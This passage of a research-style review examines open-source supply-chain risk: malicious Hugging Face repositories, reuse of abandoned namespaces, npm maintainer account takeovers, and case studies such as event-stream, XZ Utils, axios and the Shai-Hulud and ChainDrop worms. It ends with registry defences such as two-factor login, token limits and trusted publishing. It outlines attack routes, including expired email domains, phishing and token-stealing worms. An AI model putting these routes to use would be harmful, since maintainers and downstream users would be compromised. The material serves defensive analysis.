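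Closing accounts may not stop a persistent actor. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed accounts linked to the fake Qwen2 models, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security suspects a single Chinese-speaking operator but has not identified anyone. The hub's scanners had missed the threat because the harmful code was in ordinary Python rather than in a dangerous file format.

Some malicious pages don't contain models. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on pages that direct visitors to malware. *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* (Cyber Security News) describes attackers using the hub to distribute malware for malicious agent skills. If a study counted every such page as a malicious model, the fake game cheats could dominate its results.

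To measure concentration properly, researchers would need a list of confirmed malicious models with each uploader's permanent account ID. Usernames are not enough because they can change, as when the account behind the AI agent's models changed its name during the attack but kept the same ID. The list would also have to include deleted repositories and identify researchers' tests. To calculate relative rates, researchers would need each uploader's total number of models, including uploaders with no malicious ones. With evidence linking accounts to the same actor, they could also count malicious models by actor.

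### Impersonation and abandoned names

The fake OpenAI release succeeded partly because its page was nearly identical to the real one, down to a link to OpenAI's own documentation. The main visible difference was the account name, `Open-OSS`. Organisations can prove to Hugging Face that they control a web domain, which helps users distinguish them from impostors, but in 2023 only 3.19% had done so, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. When most genuine organisations are unverified, users can infer little from a lack of verification.

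A familiar name can also pass to a new owner. Hugging Face identifies each model as `Author/ModelName`. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that after an author deletes their account, someone else can register the same username. The new owner can then create a model with the old name, and any program that still requests it will download the new files. The attacker doesn't need the original author's password. Expired email domains create a similar opportunity on npm.

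Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* warns that the reuse of account names can affect cloud companies' model catalogues as well as individual developers' code. The researchers reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but said it remained a threat to anyone who chose models by name alone. Models that have moved to another account can also be vulnerable if someone registers the old account name. A download count by username would treat the original author and the attacker as the same publisher.

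Developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit, a saved version of the repository with an identifier calculated from its contents. If an attacker recreates the repository with different files, the old identifier won't match and the download will fail.

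## How exposed maintainer accounts are

Dependency graphs show how far a bad release could spread from a maintainer's account, but not how likely anyone is to take that account over. An estimate of risk needs both:

risk from an account = its reach × the chance that someone takes it over in a given year

Suppose a registry has 1,000 accounts. One reaches 100,000 packages, and the other 999 reach one package each. If every account has a 1% chance of takeover each year, attackers will reach about 1,010 packages a year on average, counting a package once for each takeover that reaches it. If the large account's chance is 0.1%, the figure falls to about 110, and if it is 10%, the figure rises to about 10,010. The average chance per account is about 1% in all three cases, so the share of weak accounts is a poor measure of risk unless one also knows which accounts are weak.

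### Expired email domains

npm users can reset a forgotten password by email. If a maintainer's address is on a personal domain and the maintainer stops paying for it, anyone can buy the domain, receive the reset email and take over the account, unless the account also requires a second factor. Zahan and colleagues searched for such accounts in the records of 1.63 million npm packages from June 2021.

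Researchers extracted about 93,000 domains from maintainers' email addresses and ran a bulk search on GoDaddy, a company that sells domains. The search listed 5,346 as available, but 33 of the first 50 they checked were not for sale, so they checked the whole list by hand. That left 2,818 available domains, so 47% of the automated matches were wrong. Maintainers with addresses at these domains controlled 8,494 packages.

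Those packages had an average of only 2.43 direct dependents and 53,000 downloads a year, so most of the weak accounts were not influential. However, Zahan and colleagues also examined 14,892 popular packages, chosen by downloads and direct dependents, and found that 33 had a maintainer with an expired domain. Those 33 averaged 383 direct dependents and 11.1 million downloads. Multiplying out the averages suggests that they account for about 61% of the direct dependents of all 8,494 packages and 81% of the downloads. The remaining packages averaged fewer than one direct dependent each.

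Popular packages were less than half as likely as npm packages in general to have a maintainer whose email domain was for sale (0.2% compared with more than 0.5%). But an attacker could target the exceptions. Zahan and colleagues checked popular packages that nobody had updated for two years and found 15 maintainer email domains for sale. The accounts using those domains had access to 899 packages.

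These are counts of apparent opportunities. Cisco Talos, a security research group, later found a couple of thousand expired domains on npm but could not recover the accounts. npm had added protections by then, and some of the addresses were out of date. A package's public record keeps the address its maintainer had when publishing that version, even if the maintainer later gives npm a new one. In May 2022, for example, a researcher claimed to have taken over the package `foreach` by buying its developer's old domain, but the developer's account already used a Gmail address. The record is probably wrong most often for inactive packages, because only a new release updates it. Talos did find vulnerable accounts on CPAN, the Perl registry, and its administrators disabled them. PyPI now checks for expired domains itself.

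### Leaked and weak passwords

In the summer of 2020, Bellon looked up the maintainers of the 500 most depended-on packages in each of three registries on HaveIBeenPwned, a website that lists the email addresses found in data breaches.

| Registry | Maintainers | With at least one leak | Average leaks per maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 744 | 609 (82%) | 8.1 |
| PyPI | 65 | 52 (80%) | 6.5 |
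| Cargo (Rust) | 174 | 137 (79%) | 5.6 |

A leak means the maintainer's email address appeared in a website breach. It gives an attacker access to the registry account only if the maintainer used the same password there and never changed it. About four in five maintainers had at least one leak, so a leak does little to identify who is likely to lose an account.

Bellon checked whether the maintainers with the most packages also had the most leaks. Only four people were in the top 50 on both lists. With 981 maintainers, one would expect two or three by chance, so the two measures seem nearly unrelated.

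Of the 185 addresses with no leaks, 84 were on personal domains, often because the owner had created an address just for npm. These addresses look safest in a leak audit, but their domains can expire.

According to Bellon, a 2017 audit by the researcher ChALkeR found that 13% of npm accounts had weak or leaked credentials, which gave access to 14% of packages. npm's *Credentials resets* reports that the company reset the exposed passwords, revoked the users' access tokens and stopped people from choosing their username as a password. By 2020 npm, PyPI and the Rust registry rejected passwords that had appeared in known breaches, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to current risk.

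Maintainers also publish credentials by accident. In *Leaving Authentication Credentials in Public Code*, Schneier cites a study by the security company GitGuardian that found almost 4,000 different secrets in 450,000 PyPI projects. Nearly 3,000 projects, or 0.7%, contained at least one. Many of these secrets give access to company servers or other services and wouldn't let an attacker publish a package.

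### Two-factor authentication and phishing

PyPI requires a second factor, but some kinds resist phishing better than others. A fake login page can capture the six-digit code a user enters from their phone and immediately pass it to the real site. A security key or passkey resists this because it responds only to the genuine web address. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 52% of its active users had a second factor of this kind. It doesn't break the figure down by the packages those users control, so the remaining users could include many of the most influential maintainers or very few.

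Phishing is a common cause of actual compromises. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* attributes five of 18 incidents to phishing, including one in which the maintainer used codes from an authenticator app. Another five began with automated GitHub workflows that ran with a project's privileges when a stranger submitted code or commented. An audit of passwords and email addresses would not have found the flaw in these workflows. Exposed tokens caused two to five incidents, and maintainers handing control to an attacker caused two or three. Only one incident involved expired domains and abandoned usernames.

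The survey doesn't attribute any of the 18 cases to a reused password. Several victims never explained how the attacker got in, so this is only tentative evidence that the registries' password rules worked.

### Dormant accounts and single maintainers

Zahan and colleagues classed 44.3% of npm maintainers as inactive, meaning that none of their packages had changed in two years. Among popular packages, 38% had gone two years without a change, but only 645 (4.3%) had no maintainer who was active anywhere on npm.

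An unused account can still have working credentials. In November 2025, during a wave of attacks on npm, PyPI (2025) investigated PyPI credentials exposed through GitHub repositories. The credentials were still valid and belonged to accounts that had not published recently. PyPI revoked them.

A package with no recent changes may be finished, so Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernie's*, looked for evidence that someone would respond to a problem. He studied 8,606 heavily used packages from 16 package managers, kept in 5,874 code repositories. In May 2026, 48.8% of the repositories were active. Another 20.2% were dormant, with little development but some sign of a maintainer in the past year. He counted 12.1% as dead because the owner had formally closed the repository or nobody had answered any of the year's reports and proposed changes. The other 18.9% had received no reports or proposed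 changes, so he could not tell whether anyone would respond.

Of the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had only one account that could publish a new version, or about one in six of all the packages in the study. Security fixes for these packages might never reach users. The accounts aren't necessarily easy to steal, though, because an absent owner may have protected theirs with a strong password and a security key.

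*Weekend at Bernie's II*, a follow-up by Nesbitt (2026), found nearly the same proportions in November. In the meantime, 189 of the repositories with an unknown status had received a report or proposed change from an outsider, and 78 of them (41%) showed no maintainer activity. Seven other repositories had disappeared along with their owner's GitHub account. Their packages still install from npm, and six of the seven list the same npm account as their only maintainer.

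Open source projects normally have a single maintainer. Josh Bressers found that 7 million of the 11.8 million projects in the ecosyste.ms database had only one. Excluding about 4 million projects whose number of maintainers was unknown, the share was roughly 90%. On npm, about 900,000 people maintained 4 million single-maintainer projects, an average of more than four each.

Zahan and colleagues treated having too many maintainers as a weakness because each one is another account to steal. They found 421 popular packages that averaged 34.6 maintainers each. But a second active maintainer might notice a bad release and remove it.

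### What npm developers consider risky

Zahan and colleagues proposed six warning signs that a package might be open to attack, two of them in two versions, and asked npm developers whether they agreed. The candidates for the survey were the 10% of maintainers who owned the most packages (47,433 people), and 470 responded.

| Warning sign | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's email domain has expired | 58.5% | 13.2% |
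| The package has installation scripts | 44.8% | 22.3% |
| Its scripts use commands such as those that download files | 67.5% | 8.1% |
| The package has had no update for years | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| A maintainer has been inactive for months or years | 57.7% | 16.6% |
| The package has many maintainers | 15.3% | 54.7% |
| A maintainer reviews changes from many contributors | 17.9% | 46.6% |
| A maintainer owns too many packages | 18.7% | 49.4% |

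Zahan and colleagues conclude that developers endorsed three of the six signs: expired domains, installation scripts and lack of maintenance. Support for installation scripts reached a majority only when the question mentioned specific commands. The last question was about owning many packages, and the researchers had selected respondents who did, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the practice is safe. Some respondents suggested other signs, including a sudden change in a package's list of maintainers and the absence of two-factor authentication.

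### Pay and workload

Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports a survey of more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists the reasons given by maintainers who had quit or considered quitting. Of these maintainers, 54% cited other priorities, 51% loss of interest, 44% burnout, and 38% too little pay, up from 32% for pay in the previous survey. These percentages exclude maintainers who had never considered quitting, so 44% is not the burnout rate among all maintainers.

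The psychologist Miranda Heath studied burnout in more depth, reviewing academic research and 57 items from the open source community and interviewing seven developers, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Such research can help explain how burnout develops, but seven interviews can't establish how common it is. None of these figures shows whether overworked maintainers control the packages with the greatest reach or protect their accounts less well.

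### Handing a project to a stranger

Zahan and colleagues suggest that overload can lead to a takeover without a stolen password. A maintainer with more packages than they can look after may accept a stranger's offer to take one over without checking who the stranger is. Their main example is event-stream, whose original maintainer, Dominic Tarr, gave control to someone who later used it for an attack. In their data, 62% of Tarr's packages were inactive, and his packages had more than 30,000 direct dependents.

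This example is weak support for the theory because the researchers chose the maintainer after the attack. By their definition, overloaded maintainers owned 66% of popular packages, so most attacks on popular packages would seem to fit the theory. To test it, they would need to compare how often overloaded and other maintainers give control to attackers.

In Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects*, Tarr said he handed over the package because the stranger seemed to be trying to help and npm developers commonly shared publishing rights. A popular 2013 blog post recommended giving access to anyone who proposed a change. Zahan and colleagues add that Tarr no longer needed the package. Loss of interest may therefore explain the handover as well as overload does, and paying maintainers more might not prevent such handovers.

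The attack on xz, a widely used compression tool, fits the theory better. *How open source projects change hands* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how fake users pressured its overworked maintainer to share control. So overload can contribute to a takeover, but one or two cases aren't enough to show how much it raises the chance.

Most strangers who take over projects probably mean well. Nesbitt cites a study by Avelino and colleagues, which found that 16% of 1,932 popular GitHub projects had lost all their core developers. Of those, 41% survived, and 86% of the survivors were each rescued by a single new core developer. A ban on handovers to newcomers might have left those roughly 109 projects without a maintainer. Debian, a Linux distribution, takes a middle course by requiring new developers to find a mentor and meet an existing member who can confirm their identity.

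Such rescues may be rare among the most heavily used packages. In Nesbitt's November follow-up, 421 repositories had become active again since May, but a new person had taken over the work in only six. An attacker may not need to persuade anyone, either. In June 2026, an attacker adopted more than 400 packages that their maintainers had given up or lost in the Arch User Repository, a collection for the Linux distribution Arch.

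### Which factor each source measures

| Source | Reach | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | Direct and transitive dependents | Not measured |
| Zahan and colleagues | Direct dependents and downloads | Expired domains and inactivity |
| Bellon | Only the most depended-on packages | Addresses in data breaches |
| PyPI | Not measured | Use of phishing-resistant login |
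| Nesbitt | Only heavily used packages | Unresponsive projects and single publishers, both indirect signs |
| Tidelift and Sonar | Not measured | Pay and reasons for quitting, both indirect signs |
| *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* | Only projects that others depend on | Causes of known compromises, without a rate |

Zahan and colleagues come closest to measuring both factors for the same packages, but an expired domain is only one way in. The chance of a takeover is itself a product:

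chance of takeover = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

Account audits provide evidence about how likely an attack on an account is to succeed. The chance of being attacked probably rises with reach, because an attacker gains more from a popular package. A maintainer with enormous reach and good security could therefore face a higher chance of takeover than a careless one whose packages nobody uses. A registry could estimate the chance of takeover by combining each account's reach with its login method, its stored tokens and the attacks it has faced. Outsiders can calculate the reach, but most of the other data is in the registry's private records.

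## Case reports of trusted publishers taken over

In some of the best-documented takeovers since 2018, attackers accepted publishing rights from a maintainer who no longer wanted a project, or tricked experienced maintainers into giving up control of their accounts or computers. Since September 2025, attackers have also used malware that steals each victim's credentials and publishes itself in that victim's packages. Many attackers get in through methods like these rather than through the weak passwords and expired domains that account audits look for.

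### A reused password

On 12 July 2018 an attacker logged in to the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a code-checking tool. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the maintainer had reused their npm password on several other sites and had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attacker presumably found the password in a breach of one of those sites.

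The attacker released a malicious version of eslint-config-eslint, withdrew it after 36 minutes, and then released a malicious version of eslint-scope. Both versions sent the attacker a settings file from the computer of anyone who installed them. This file typically contains tokens for publishing on npm. A user reported the problem 37 minutes after the eslint-scope release, and npm removed that version just under two hours after its release.

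The attacker could still use any stolen tokens after npm removed the package. About six hours later, at 18:42 UTC, npm cancelled every token issued before 12:30 that day. Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident* reports that tokens might have been stolen from about 4,500 accounts, with no evidence that anyone had misused them. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the average npm maintainer controlled almost 4.5 packages in 2018. At that rate, the tokens could have given the attacker access to roughly 20,000 packages, or fewer if some accounts shared packages.

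### Projects handed to a stranger

Dominic Tarr gave the attacker publishing rights to event-stream, so the attacker didn't need to steal anything. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the takeover in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. A user called right9ctrl offered to help in August or early September 2018 and made several harmless improvements. On 9 September, right9ctrl added the package flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time, as a dependency of event-stream.

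On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream added the malicious code. Because event-stream accepted any compatible version of flatmap-stream, its users began to receive this code without a new release of event-stream. right9ctrl removed the dependency from event-stream's next major version, 4.0.0, so anyone who checked only the newest version would have found nothing wrong, while many projects kept installing the older one.

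The malicious code worked only when the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, built their application. It then became part of the wallet and stole the private keys of accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) confirms that Copay released several infected versions to the public.

In late October a developer noticed an unexpected warning about an outdated function. The warning turned out to come from the malicious code. Another user reported a suspected attack on 20 November, and npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) mentions 8 million downloads during that time. Arvanitis and colleagues report that the attack directly affected several users but don't say how much was stolen.

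Fake users put pressure on the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool. A contributor known as Jia Tan worked on the project for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins and announced it on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March, about five weeks after the first malicious release. By then, it had mostly reached test versions of Linux distributions, and no victims have been confirmed.

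### Tricked maintainers

In September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintains the npm packages chalk and debug, fell for a phishing message. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the attack put malware in 18 of his packages, which together had more than 2.5 billion downloads a week. That is about 3% of npm's total traffic in 2024.

The malware changed the destination of cryptocurrency payments in a web browser. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the attack affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (2026). But public tracing of the attackers' wallets put the thefts at less than $1,000. To steal more, the attackers needed developers to rebuild their websites with the malicious code and visitors to make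 payments there before anyone noticed, which was unlikely within two hours.

The attack on axios, a package for sending web requests with more than 100 million downloads a week, took more effort. Solar Designer (2026) quoted the lead maintainer's account in *Re*, a message to the oss-security mailing list. About two weeks before the malicious releases, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video call with what seemed to be a group of people. During the call, he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attacker remote access to the computer and his npm credentials.

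The attacker published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, and version 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. Updating both the old and new version lines let the attacker reach projects on either one. SecureLayer7's *Axios NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) puts the first confirmed infection 89 seconds after publication.

Users began reporting the attack at around 01:00, but the attacker used the maintainer's account to delete their reports from the project's GitHub page. Another member of the project then warned users and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared. Datadog Security Labs (2026) disclosed that several components maintained by Datadog, a software monitoring company, were affected. There is no reliable count of victims.

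### Amazon's attribution to a North Korean group

In July 2026 Amazon linked the attacks on chalk, debug and axios to a North Korean group known by several names, including Sapphire Sleet and BlueNoroff. It also linked the group to the March 2025 compromise of typo-crypto, a little-known package. Three separate operations targeted the four packages over about a year.

Amazon made this attribution with "medium confidence", based on similar methods, reused code and evidence about the servers that controlled the malware. Reused code is weak evidence by itself, but the server evidence strengthens the link. If Amazon is right, one actor was behind attacks that a count by account would attribute to unrelated publishers, most or all of whom were victims.

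### Malware that spreads from publisher to publisher

The worm Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated what the ESLint attacker could have done with the stolen tokens. When someone installs an infected package, the malware searches the computer for credentials. If it finds a suitable npm token, it adds itself to other packages that the token's owner can publish. Anyone who installs one of those packages may spread it further.

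This makes maintainer reach an incomplete guide to the damage one account can do. A worm can move between two packages even if neither depends on the other, as long as someone who publishes one has installed the other. The number of publishers that each infected publisher goes on to infect is roughly

R = infected packages per publisher × installations of each before removal × share of installations that expose a new publisher's usable token

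Suppose each infected publisher has 15 packages, people install each one 200 times before npm removes it, and one installation in 2,000 exposes a usable token. Then R = 15 × 200 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5, and the outbreak grows. If npm removes the packages twice as fast, R falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out.

The September 2025 worm outbreak involved 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, according to Briefly. GitHub believed the outbreak could have continued indefinitely if GitHub and the packages' maintainers hadn't acted quickly. A new version of the worm followed in November.

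Another variant, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared in late April 2026. Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm* attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May, in about six minutes, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. The malware's code then leaked, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, so anyone could have carried out later attacks that used it.

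The first major attack with the leaked code affected 32 packages that Red Hat publishes on npm. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The attacker used the account to add malicious code to Red Hat's projects, and the company's automated build system published the infected packages on 1 June.

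Reports of the attack on Red Hat's npm packages disagree about its timing and the packages' download counts. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*, cites an analysis in which all 32 packages appeared within 72 seconds. But Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) describes two bursts of releases almost three hours apart, so the 72 seconds can't cover the whole attack. Mascellino also puts the packages' total downloads at about 9.8 million, while the SANS Internet Storm Center reports about 80,000 a week. Both figures could be right if the larger one covers the packages' whole history, since 80,000 downloads a week would reach 9.8 million in a little over two years.

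By the next day npm no longer offered the malicious versions, and Red Hat had published clean ones. The company later found that none of its products contained the malicious code and that customers didn't need to do anything. The packages were parts of one of Red Hat's websites, and the company had not released a new version of the site during the attack. These findings do not cover outside developers who may have installed the packages directly.

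The attacks continued in July, when Microsoft (2026) identified a compromise of the npm organisation behind AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages.

### The August 2026 attack

In August 2026, security companies and news sites reported the same attack on npm under the names keyv, Mini Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop. The attack began with keyv, a package for storing data. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, called the malware ChainDrop and identified it as a descendant of Shai-Hulud. Microsoft called it a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud.

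The reports appear to describe one attack. Likhith, Microsoft and Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) list identical fingerprints for the malicious files and identify the same record on the Ethereum blockchain as the place where the malware looked up the attacker's current server. A Singapore government advisory, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, also treats the keyv and Shai-Hulud reports as one attack. The similar names alone would not prove this, since Mini Shai-Hulud also refers to the attacks of the previous spring.

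The attacker first took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintains keyv and several related packages. At 09:35 UTC on 4 August, Wray's automated release system published the infected keyv 6.0.0. Ten more of his packages followed between 10:09 and 10:28, all with valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the source and build process behind a release. Within three minutes of the keyv release, malicious code had also appeared in another publisher's package. By 13:20, Likhith had counted 444 affected packages, including Wray's 11, and 2,212 malicious versions.

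Of these 433 packages, 68% came from a few organisations. The names of 141 began with `@servicetitan`, 78 with `@onereach` and 74 with `@or-sdk`. The last two groups probably belong to the same company, since their names are related and the worm reached both at about the same time. Credentials from only two companies might therefore account for two thirds of the infected packages.

Downloads were concentrated in a few packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a combined figure of two billion monthly installs for more than 430 packages. But Likhith's weekly figures for just three of Wray's packages (keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache) add up to about 451 million, or almost two billion in an average month. The hundreds of other packages therefore contributed little to the combined figure.

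Counts of the infected packages vary widely. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep verified 353 malicious versions of 79 packages, while another company, Aikido, counted at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions. Timing can't explain all of the difference, because Aikido counted more packages than Likhith but fewer versions. No complete public list was available to check the larger totals.

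npm withdrew keyv 6.0.0 after about 100 minutes. By 18:10 all 11 of Wray's original packages were safe again, but infected packages from Deliveroo and Picsart had been available for more than seven hours. The worm stole publishing credentials from more than a dozen organisations. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who installed the packages or a total for their losses.

The malware could remain a danger after the packages were removed, because it could also use stolen GitHub credentials to add itself to a project's Claude Code and VS Code settings. According to Elastic Security Labs, a developer could then become infected just by opening the project, without installing anything from npm.

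### Potential reach and known harm

The two 2018 attacks on npm used packages with less reach than many others. In the 2018 graph, event-stream ranked outside the 1,000 most influential packages, and eslint-scope ranked below hundreds of others. There is no comparable ranking for the packages used in later attacks, but the outcomes of those attacks also differ greatly from what the packages' popularity would suggest.

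| Attack | Account first compromised | Packages | Time until removal | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eslint-scope, 2018 | An ESLint maintainer's npm account | 2 | Just under 2 hours | About 4,500 accounts possibly exposed, no known misuse |
| event-stream, 2018 | None: the owner gave away publishing rights | 2 | 52 days | Several users of a Bitcoin wallet |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | None: a contributor gained release rights | 1 | About 5 weeks | No confirmed victims |
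| chalk and debug, 2025 | Josh Junon's npm account | 18 | About 2 hours | One in ten cloud environments affected, less than $1,000 stolen |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Unclear | 195 | Varied | Stolen credentials, no reliable total |
| axios, 2026 | The lead maintainer's computer and npm account | 1, plus a malicious dependency | Just under 3 hours | Datadog components affected, no reliable total |
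| Red Hat, 2026 | A GitHub account with access to Red Hat's projects | 32 | Within about a day | None found in Red Hat's products |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Jared Wray's GitHub account | 444 by one count | About 100 minutes for keyv, over 7 hours for some others | Credentials stolen from over a dozen organisations |

Reach is only one of several factors that determine the harm:

harm = projects within reach × share that install the malicious release × share on which the malware works × average loss

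ChainDrop shows how much the share of projects that install a release can matter. keyv had about 154 million downloads a week, but at an average rate only about 1.5 million would have come in the 100 minutes before npm withdrew version 6.0.0, and many of those would have been for older versions. A project that accepted `^5.6.0`, for example, would not have updated to 6.0.0, because npm's default ranges exclude new major versions. The attacker partly got around this by making 6.0.0 the version npm offered to anyone who didn't request a specific one. The worm numbered its own releases as small fixes, which the default ranges accept, so they were harder to avoid.

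In the event-stream attack, millions of downloads had no effect because the malware worked only in the Copay wallet. But a single infected build of Copay could expose everyone who installed that version. These users don't appear in npm's dependency graph, so event-stream's reach in that graph overstated the harm to most npm projects and left out the people the attacker wanted to rob.

The average loss depends on what the attacker can do with the stolen data. The ESLint attacker may have obtained thousands of publishing tokens, but npm cancelled them, and no one is known to have used them first. The axios attacker gained remote access to victims' computers and could have stolen much more from each.

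How attackers gain access seems to affect how long they go unnoticed. npm removed the malicious releases of eslint-scope and axios within three hours, while those of event-stream and XZ Utils lasted for weeks. Someone using a stolen account may have to act before the owner notices, but an accepted maintainer has time to hide the malicious code and limit it to a few targets. Waiting three days before installing new releases would probably have protected most users from the eslint-scope and axios attacks, but not from the one on event-stream. This pattern is suggestive at best, because only two of the cases were long-lasting.

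### Attacks that failed or went unseen

These reports can't show how often takeovers happen, because researchers don't know how many maintainers attackers targeted or how many attacks succeeded.

Failed attacks rarely lead to a detailed public report. The axios maintainer wrote that the attack on him resembled earlier campaigns against other open source developers, but a developer who becomes suspicious and leaves the call has no malicious release to explain. Gaining control of two accounts would be a success rate of about 7% if the group approached 30 maintainers and 0.1% if it approached 2,000, but the published reports would look the same in either case.

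Some successful attacks also go unnoticed for a long time. Amazon discovered the malicious file in typo-crypto only while investigating the axios attack, at least a year after the group had added it. The package had few downloads, so few people were likely to notice. The event-stream attack might have lasted longer if the attacker hadn't used an outdated function that triggered a warning. Takeovers of obscure packages and attacks on a few chosen victims are therefore probably underrepresented among the known cases.

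## What happened when registries put controls on publishers

In February 2022 npm began requiring maintainers of its 100 most depended-on packages to use two-factor authentication. npm and PyPI have since tightened how publishers log in, store credentials and release new versions. Researchers can treat each new rule as a natural experiment, comparing attacks before and after it, or packages it covers with packages it leaves out. The evidence so far suggests that the rules closed some routes into popular packages, and that attackers now often go through the automated systems that build and release those packages. It doesn't show whether takeovers have become rarer.

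### Two-factor login

npm introduced the requirement in stages. The first group, according to GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022), maintained the top 100 packages by number of dependents. npm extended the rule to the top 500 in May, as GitHub's *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) announced. From 1 November it covered every "high-impact" package, which GitHub's *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) defines as one with more than 1 million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependents.

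Few packages meet the download threshold. By Josh Bressers's count, only about 13,000 npm packages have even a million downloads a month. Like the simulated programme that vetted 140 influential maintainers, the rule targeted the accounts with the most reach, but it covered how maintainers logged in rather than their identities.

PyPI first required two-factor authentication from new users and then, from 1 January 2024, from everyone, according to the titles of its announcements. The Python newsletter Snake Signals reports that in 2025 PyPI also began blocking maintainers' expired email domains.

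Two-factor authentication would probably have stopped the 2018 attack on ESLint, whose maintainer had reused a password. The survey of 18 compromises from 2024 and 2025 attributed none to a reused password. Two-factor authentication may explain that, but so may the registries' ban on leaked passwords.

Josh Junon lost control of his npm account to phishing in September 2025, even though his packages were far above npm's threshold. PyPI added a further check that year, requiring users who log in with a code from an authenticator app to confirm the login by email. PyPI reports more than 45,000 unique verified logins since then, but this figure doesn't show how many attackers the check stopped.

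### Stored tokens

A second factor at login offers little protection against an attacker who steals a token that bypasses it. The Shai-Hulud worm spread through stolen npm tokens in September 2025. GitHub removed the infected packages, blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware, and set out stricter publishing rules in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

npm introduced the new rules over the next three months. New tokens that can publish now last at most 90 days, whereas previously they could last indefinitely, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) applied the same limit to existing tokens and made new ones require a second factor, unless the owner turns on a "bypass" option meant for automated systems. On 9 December npm cancelled all its older "classic" tokens and began ending login sessions after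 two hours, as GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) explains.

A time limit on tokens helps most against old leaks, because a token accidentally published a year ago no longer works. It helps much less against a worm that uses a token within minutes of stealing it. If a maintainer replaces a token every 90 days, one stolen at a random moment works for another 45 days on average.

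The worm returned at least twice after npm cancelled the classic tokens. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* counts the May 2026 attack on TanStack as the fifth wave in eight months. The fourth hit four packages from the software company SAP on 29 April.

Tokens that bypass two-factor authentication remained a weakness. Until summer 2026, an attacker who stole one could create more tokens or add a maintainer, and so keep access after the owner cancelled it. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced the end of this on 31 July. These tokens can still publish directly until about January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private packages and submit releases for a maintainer to approve.

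npm also slowed down changes to accounts. In several attacks, the intruder had changed an account's email address, created a new token and published malware. Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026), npm has stopped high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code, a backup for a lost second factor. It also sends an alert to the old address. In September npm extended the hold after a recovery-code login to every account, as GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026) describes. The hold after an email change still seems to cover only high-impact accounts.

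### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. npm has offered it since July 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* compares the set-up to a policy on who may publish what, and from where. With GitHub, it works like this:

1. The maintainer tells npm which code repository and which workflow file may publish the package. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically.
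2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token stating which repository and workflow it belongs to.
3. The workflow sends the identity token to npm, which compares it with the maintainer's settings.
4. If the details match, npm returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow uses this credential to publish the new version.

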